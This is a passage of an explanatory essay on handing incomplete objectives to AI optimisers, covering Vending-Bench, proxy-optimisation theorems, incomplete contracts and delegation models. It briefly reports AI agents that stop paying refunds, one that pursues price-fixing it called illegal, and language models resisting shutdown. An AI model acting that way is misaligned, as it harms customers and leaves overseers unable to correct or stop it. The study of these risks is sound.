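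The rent alone comes to $270,000 over three years, so the shop has to trade well to survive on its own. But its founders told Observer that they care less about retail profits than about finding out what an agent can and can't manage, and Petersson said that failures are fine because they provide information. An agent that hid its mistakes to protect sales would defeat that purpose, even though it helped the shop. The shop's takings are only a proxy for what the founders want, even though the two of them agree and designed the business themselves.

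Luna's decisions about shifts or pay affect two real employees, and resetting a simulation can't undo those effects. The profit figure includes their wages only as a cost. Luna also can't excuse bad conduct on the grounds that the people affected are simulated, as the models in Vending-Bench could with their customers.

### Agents that choose their own business

In all these cases somebody had already decided that the business would be a vending machine, a shop or a café. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, the agents think up their own businesses and compete to make the most profit in the real world. Their ideas have included same-day printing of funeral programmes and a rush translation service.

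The 15 businesses in the results had made 12 sales in total, and each had lost between $18 and $503. Many new businesses lose money at first, and the sums are too small to tell whether any of these ideas was good. The test still differs importantly from Vending-Bench because nobody can list the possible businesses in advance, which makes the problem ill structured in Simon's sense.

The goal is still profit, though, and the agents don't have to ask whose profit, by when, or how much harm to others is acceptable. Company directors often disagree about these questions. None of these tests shows whether an agent could help directors find objectives they had left out, notice that two directors meant different things by "growth", or tell them that a target they had set was only a means to something else. The simulated conversations about San Francisco's timetables came closer to testing this,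 but the preferences to be discovered were already complete.

A harder test could give the agent three owners who disagree, as Anna, Ben and Carla do, and no agreed way to score the result. Evaluators would first check whether the agent asked the owners anything before it ordered the stock.

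## Models of handing over an incomplete objective

The objective in Vending-Bench gave no credit for refunds, and some agents stopped paying them. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models omissions like this one mathematically to determine when an optimiser with an incomplete objective leaves its principal worse off than before it started.

### Attributes that share limited resources

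In the model, the principal cares about several attributes and always prefers more of each. The attributes draw on shared resources, so beyond some point increasing one reduces another. Each attribute has a lowest possible level. The principal gives the optimiser a proxy that includes only some of the attributes, and the optimiser changes the world until the proxy is as high as possible.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a feed of recommended content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and the well-being of the community. They put only revenue and engagement quality into the proxy, because community well-being in particular is very hard to measure. In the simulation, total value to the designers rose at first, levelled off and then fell. The designers eventually lost value whichever two attributes the proxy contained.

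If the optimiser settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lowest level. To prove this, suppose one of them were still above its minimum. The optimiser could lower it slightly without affecting the proxy, and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes. That would increase the proxy, so the state was not final.

The lowest level might be tolerable, so this result alone does not show that the principal loses anything. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem shows that, for any level of value, however bad, the optimiser will eventually push value to that level or below if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds whichever attributes the proxy contains.

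The theorem holds if and only if the problem meets a condition called compactness. Roughly, for any chosen level of value, a large enough change to the world in any direction is either infeasible or takes value below that level. Diminishing returns can produce compactness, because each further unit of an attribute adds less value while the units given up elsewhere matter at least as much as before.

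The proof uses the same exchange of resources. By compactness, some state has the highest proxy score among all feasible states with at least the chosen level of value. From that state, the optimiser can raise the proxy further by taking a little more from an omitted attribute. The new state has a higher proxy score than every feasible state with at least the chosen level of value, so its own value must be below that level. An optimiser that keeps raising the proxy ends up in states like this one, with less than the chosen level of value.

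### Twelve units and three attributes

Suppose an organisation has 12 units of resources to divide among attributes *a*, *b* and *c*, none of which can go below zero. The true value is √*a* + √*b* + √*c*, so each extra unit of an attribute adds less than the one before. The proxy is √*a* + √*b*. The organisation starts at (3, 3, 6), and the optimiser moves resources from *c* to the other two in equal amounts:

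| *a*, *b*, *c* | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 6 | 3.46 | 5.91 |
| 4, 4, 4 | 4.00 | **6.00** |
| 5, 5, 2 | 4.47 | 5.89 |
| 6, 6, 0 | **4.90** | 4.90 |

Optimisation helps at first because *c* started with more than its best share. The true value peaks at (4, 4, 4) and drops below its starting level at about (4.9, 4.9, 2.2), while the proxy rises throughout. A trial that ended at (4, 4, 4) would have been a real success, with no sign that further optimisation would lower the true value.

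The loss is limited here because *c* stops at zero. Suppose instead that attributes can go below zero, as a bank balance can, and that each unit below zero takes one point off the true value. The optimiser can run *c* down to −20 and give 16 units each to *a* and *b*, for a value of 4 + 4 − 20 = −12. If *c* can fall to −60, the value is 6 + 6 − 60 = −48. The main theorem describes this kind of unlimited harm.

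### When an omission does harm

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth replies that compactness is the wrong condition. It is too weak in one way, because it doesn't guarantee that the principal ends up worse off than at the start. An omitted attribute may reach its minimum before its decline has done much damage. If the organisation had started at (1, 1, 1), with nine units idle, optimising the proxy would have raised the organisation's value from 3 to 4.90.

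Compactness is also too strong, since it excludes every case with a limit to how bad things can get. A poor proxy can do harm in those cases too. The original 12-unit example is one of them, and the main theorem doesn't cover it.

Neth proposes two other conditions:

- *Minimal Balance*: in every state with the highest true value, at least one omitted attribute is above its minimum.
- *Actual Balance*: at least one omitted attribute is above its minimum now, and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present one.

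The optimiser drives every omitted attribute to its minimum. If Minimal Balance holds, it therefore misses the best state, and if Actual Balance holds, it also ends up in a worse state than the one it started from. Both conditions hold from (3, 3, 6), since no division that gives *c* nothing is worth more than 4.90. Only Minimal Balance holds from (1, 1, 1).

If even Minimal Balance fails, the omission may be harmless. In one of Neth's examples, the true value is *x* + 2*y*, the two attributes can add up to at most 5, and the proxy includes only *y*. The best plan puts everything into *y*, and maximising the proxy gives the same plan. An organisation can safely leave out an attribute if the best plan would give it no resources.

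Neth measures the loss from using a proxy in two ways. Ideal proxy loss compares the proxy's result with the best state, and is 6.00 − 4.90 = 1.10 in the example. Finding out the true objective and optimising that instead is therefore worth up to 1.10 to the organisation. Actual proxy loss compares the proxy's result with the starting point. It is 1.01 from (3, 3, 6) but −1.90, a gain, from (1, 1, 1), so an organisation that starts in bad shape may do much better with a crude objective than with none.

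Actual Balance also requires less of the principal than compactness does, because the principal only has to rank states from better to worse and can leave some pairs unranked. A board that can't rank two strategies may still be sure that the company would be worse off if no customer trusted it.

### How far the argument applies to organisations

Most organisations do not risk unlimited harm. Bankruptcy usually ends a company's losses, and laws and contracts stop companies from cutting safety or wages to nothing. Few optimisers control everything that matters. In a coalition like the one Cyert and March described, departments defend their own shares. According to NeurIPS's published summary of the reviews, some reviewers of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) doubted that its results applied to current real-world settings.

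Neth's more modest claim is harder to dismiss, because staff goodwill and equipment upkeep are seldom at their minimum in a working organisation, and losing either completely would probably outweigh any gain elsewhere. If so, an optimiser with a fixed, incomplete objective will do harm once it has enough time and control. But Neth acknowledges that the theorems, which concern the long run, don't show how soon the harm begins. Boston's bus program did not reach the point of harm, because limits on walks and rides protected the students while it reduced the number of buses.

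Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, examine what happens when increasingly capable agents pursue a fixed objective that scores only outcomes. Under conditions they set out, a sufficiently capable agent produces a catastrophe unless the principal supplies an impractically large amount of information about what it wants. An agent that acts at random is useless but fairly safe, because serious damage takes skill. For example, a coding agent at an electricity company would need considerable competence even to get a software change accepted.

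Marklund and colleagues also find that limiting capability by the right amount produces results that are good as well as safe. Likewise, in the 12-unit example, an optimiser only strong enough to take two units from *c* would stop at the best possible state. But choosing that limit requires knowing how much *c* matters, which the proxy leaves out.

For organisations, then, the argument against open-ended optimisation is stronger than the argument against optimisation in general. A fixed proxy can be useful over a limited range, as long as something other than the proxy determines where to stop.

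### Revising the proxy along the way

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest that the principal replace the proxy as the situation changes. They define an attribute's sensitivity as, roughly, the value gained by spending one more unit of resources on it. In the 12-unit example, the sensitivities are:

| *a*, *b*, *c* | Sensitivity of *a* and *b* | Sensitivity of *c* |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
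| 4, 4, 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 5, 5, 2 | 0.22 | 0.35 |

A proxy made of *a* and *b* is right at the start and wrong after (4, 4, 4). Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a proxy made of the most sensitive attributes brings a true gain within some distance of the starting point. The principal can then choose a new proxy. The optimiser must move slowly enough for the principal to react, and it must not waste resources, because a wasteful optimiser could destroy a large amount of *c* for a tiny gain in *a*.

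San Francisco's officials did something similar when they looked at timetables and changed what they asked for. But they revised their requests before any school's hours had changed, whereas the principal in the model revises the proxy while the optimiser is already changing the world, when mistakes do much more harm.

Neth objects that the principal needs to know the sensitivity of every attribute, including those it left out because they were hard to measure. A principal who knew all that would hardly need a proxy. Neth describes a less demanding method, "chill optimization", which requires only a sense of whether true value is rising or falling. The principal optimises the proxy until things seem to be getting worse, then stops and tries to build a better one.

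Even that can be hard to judge. The harm may appear late, or a recession may make a useful plan look bad. The organisation may also have legal or institutional reasons to carry on, and an AI system may prevent people from switching it off. Neth notes some evidence that current language models resist being shut down, though it is unclear how much of this is role-play.

### Limiting changes to everything else

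A principal can instead forbid the optimiser to change any attribute that the proxy doesn't mention. With a suitable proxy, every gain in the proxy is then a gain in true value, but the optimiser also misses improvements. From (3, 3, 6), with *c* fixed at 6, it can't improve the proxy, because *a* and *b* already have equal shares. If *c* may fall by up to 2, the optimiser reaches the best state. If *c* may fall by up to 4, it reaches (5, 5, 2), which is slightly worse than the start.

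Setting such a limit requires knowing that *c* exists and roughly how much it matters. Researchers have therefore tried penalising changes to the world in general, which also protects attributes nobody thought of. In Boston, a limit on how far start times could move would have protected many family arrangements that nobody had listed, but it would probably have left more teenagers with early starts.

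Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that revising the proxy and holding the other attributes still can together lead to the best state. In each round, the proxy contains only the most and the least sensitive attributes, and everything else stays fixed. Starting from (1, 3, 8), the optimiser first evens out *a* and *c*, then *b* and *c*, then *a* and *c* again:

| Round | *a*, *b*, *c* | True value |
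|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, 3, 8 | 5.56 |
| 1 | 4.5, 3, 4.5 | 5.97 |
| 2 | 4.5, 3.75, 3.75 | 5.99 |
| 3 | 4.125, 3.75, 4.125 | 6.00 |

The combination also has the drawbacks of both methods. The principal must measure every attribute's sensitivity in each round, and the optimiser must be able to leave the other attributes unchanged.

### Making the optimiser ask

Another approach is to build an optimiser that treats the principal's objective as unknown and tries to learn it. In a 2016 model by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues, a person and a machine pursue the same objective, which the machine does not know at first. The machine therefore has a reason to ask questions before it acts.

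The 12-unit example illustrates the value of asking a question. Suppose the optimiser thinks there is an even chance that *c* matters. If it can't ask, its best choice is a compromise at about (5.33, 5.33, 1.33), with an expected value of 5.20. If it asks and gets a correct answer, it can choose (4, 4, 4) if *c* matters and (6, 6, 0) if it doesn't, for an expected value of (6.00 + 4.90) ÷ 2 = 5.45. It should therefore ask if doing so reduces the value by less than 0.25.

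If there is a 1 per cent chance that *c* matters, the question is worth only about 0.01. An optimiser that treats its proxy as complete puts that chance at zero, so the question is worth nothing to it and it will never ask.

Questions take up the principal's time, and an optimiser can't ask about an objective it has never considered. If it is unsure how to weight *a* against *b* but has never considered *c*, it will ask only about *a* and *b*. Even if it asks at the right moment, the answers may mislead it, because people often forget objectives, their stated trade-offs depend on the form of the question, and they might answer differently the next day.

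### Incomplete contracts

People have long delegated decisions to each other through incomplete instructions. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares an AI system's objective with a contract. A complete contract would specify the agent's reward for every action in every circumstance. Real contracts are incomplete because nobody can foresee every circumstance, writing them all down costs too much, and courts can't verify some of the facts.

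One of their examples is a promise to pay 200 dollars for 100 pounds of peas delivered next Tuesday. It looks complete, but it has no terms for a hurricane destroying the crop or the peas arriving rotten. Such contracts still work because law and culture supply the missing terms, and each party can expect a court to apply them in a dispute.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that errors in an AI system's objective are as routine as gaps in contracts, and have similar causes. Some gaps in contracts are deliberate. The parties may expect to know more later, so they plan to renegotiate or let a third party decide. An organisation could similarly schedule a review of an uncertain weight in an optimiser's objective instead of guessing it now.

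But an optimiser won't necessarily fill the gaps that a person would. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose research on AI that can use the surrounding law and culture to interpret an incomplete instruction, as people do. Language models have since learned a great deal about both. The simulated vending businesses suggest that this knowledge is not enough, because one model called price-fixing illegal and later pursued it anyway.

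Law and culture also have limits, because they supply no standard term to complete the contract for many strategic trade-offs. They settle what to do about rotten peas, but no custom determines how many jobs a company should give up for another million dollars of profit. A human manager facing that question has to consult the board or make a judgement and answer for it.

### Winning agreement for an AI's strategy

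Even a good objective achieves little if managers ignore the resulting plan. In *AI as Strategist*, Gans (2025) studies when an AI could get people in an organisation to follow its strategy. He uses the economist Eric Van den Steen's definition of strategy as "the smallest set of choices to optimally guide other choices".

In the model, three managers each make one decision. Each decision has a best answer on its own, and the organisation also earns more if the decisions fit together. The strategist, human or AI, can control a decision or announce a recommendation. The manager follows a recommendation with some probability, which Gans calls agreement.

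His main result is that formal control adds less as agreement rises. Two of his examples show why. The first three rows give his figures, and the last two follow from his rule for how often a decision is right, leaving aside the benefits of coordination:

| | Supply chain | Entering a new market |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the AI is right | 90% | 70% |
| Chance that the manager is right | 80% | 60% |
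| Chance that the manager follows the AI | 85% | 40% |
| Chance of a right decision if the AI only advises | 88.5% | 64% |
| Gain from giving the AI control | 1.5 points | 6 points |

The AI's judgement is ten points better than the manager's in both cases, but control is worth four times as much where managers are less willing to listen. Gans concludes that an AI may need the least authority where it performs best, because managers there can see from the data that its advice is good.

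That conclusion depends on his assumption that AI is strongest, and most persuasive, where data are plentiful. Gans calls his picture of AI a "caricature" and the paper a thought experiment. He has no data on how managers respond to an AI's advice, so the agreement figures are illustrations.

A more serious limitation for an incomplete objective is that everyone in the model accepts revenue as the measure of success. Managers disagree with the strategist only about which choice is right. In a real company, a manager may reject a plan because it would damage something the objective left out. Giving the AI control would then overrule the person who noticed the problem. High agreement isn't proof that the objective is sound, since the managers may be relying on the same proxy.

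### Beliefs, values and reach

Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, allow the principal and the agent to want different things. They distinguish differences in the accuracy of beliefs, in values, and in reach (the decision problems and options available to each).

Their main result is that a principal should hand over every possible decision only if the agent's values are almost exactly the same as her own and she would defer to its beliefs. If she still prefers plan A to plan B even after learning how the agent thinks, while the agent prefers B, she should keep the choice between them for herself. But for a narrower set of decisions, the agent's better information can make up for its different values.

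In one of their examples, Alice decides whether to open a box that contains −400, 25, 100 or 225 dollars, each equally likely. The average is −12.50, so on her own she leaves it closed and gets nothing. Bob can look in another box first, which rules out one of the wrong amounts. But he judges gains and losses by their square roots, so to him losing 400 is only four times as bad as winning 25 is good. He opens Alice's box when he has ruled out −400, which guarantees her a gain, but also when he has ruled out 25, which loses her money on average. If he leaves it closed whenever he is indifferent, his choices still earn her about 23 dollars on average.

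Alice should therefore delegate if Bob charges less than that. Herrmann and colleagues recommend delegating at a fee of 50 dollars, which can't be right if she cares only about her average winnings, because even a Bob who shared her values completely could earn her only about 29 dollars before the fee. The general point holds with a smaller fee.

Delegating to an agent with greater reach can be worthwhile even when the agent has no better information. In another example, Alice can open three boxes, which are worth 0.67 each on average if she opens only those with an expected payoff of at least zero. Bob has the same beliefs and values but can also open two better boxes, which raises his average to 1.90. Alice would gain from delegating to him even if he charged 1 per box. Greater reach can also make things worse, for instance if a capable agent gets into high-stakes negotiations that the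 principal would never have faced.

Herrmann and colleagues assume that principal and agent both maximise expected utility, with consistent probabilities and a complete utility function. They accept that this rarely holds in practice, particularly for AI systems based on neural networks. The assumption is also strong for an organisation. A board needs its utility function to compare an agent's choices with its own, but it may have been unable to write that function down.
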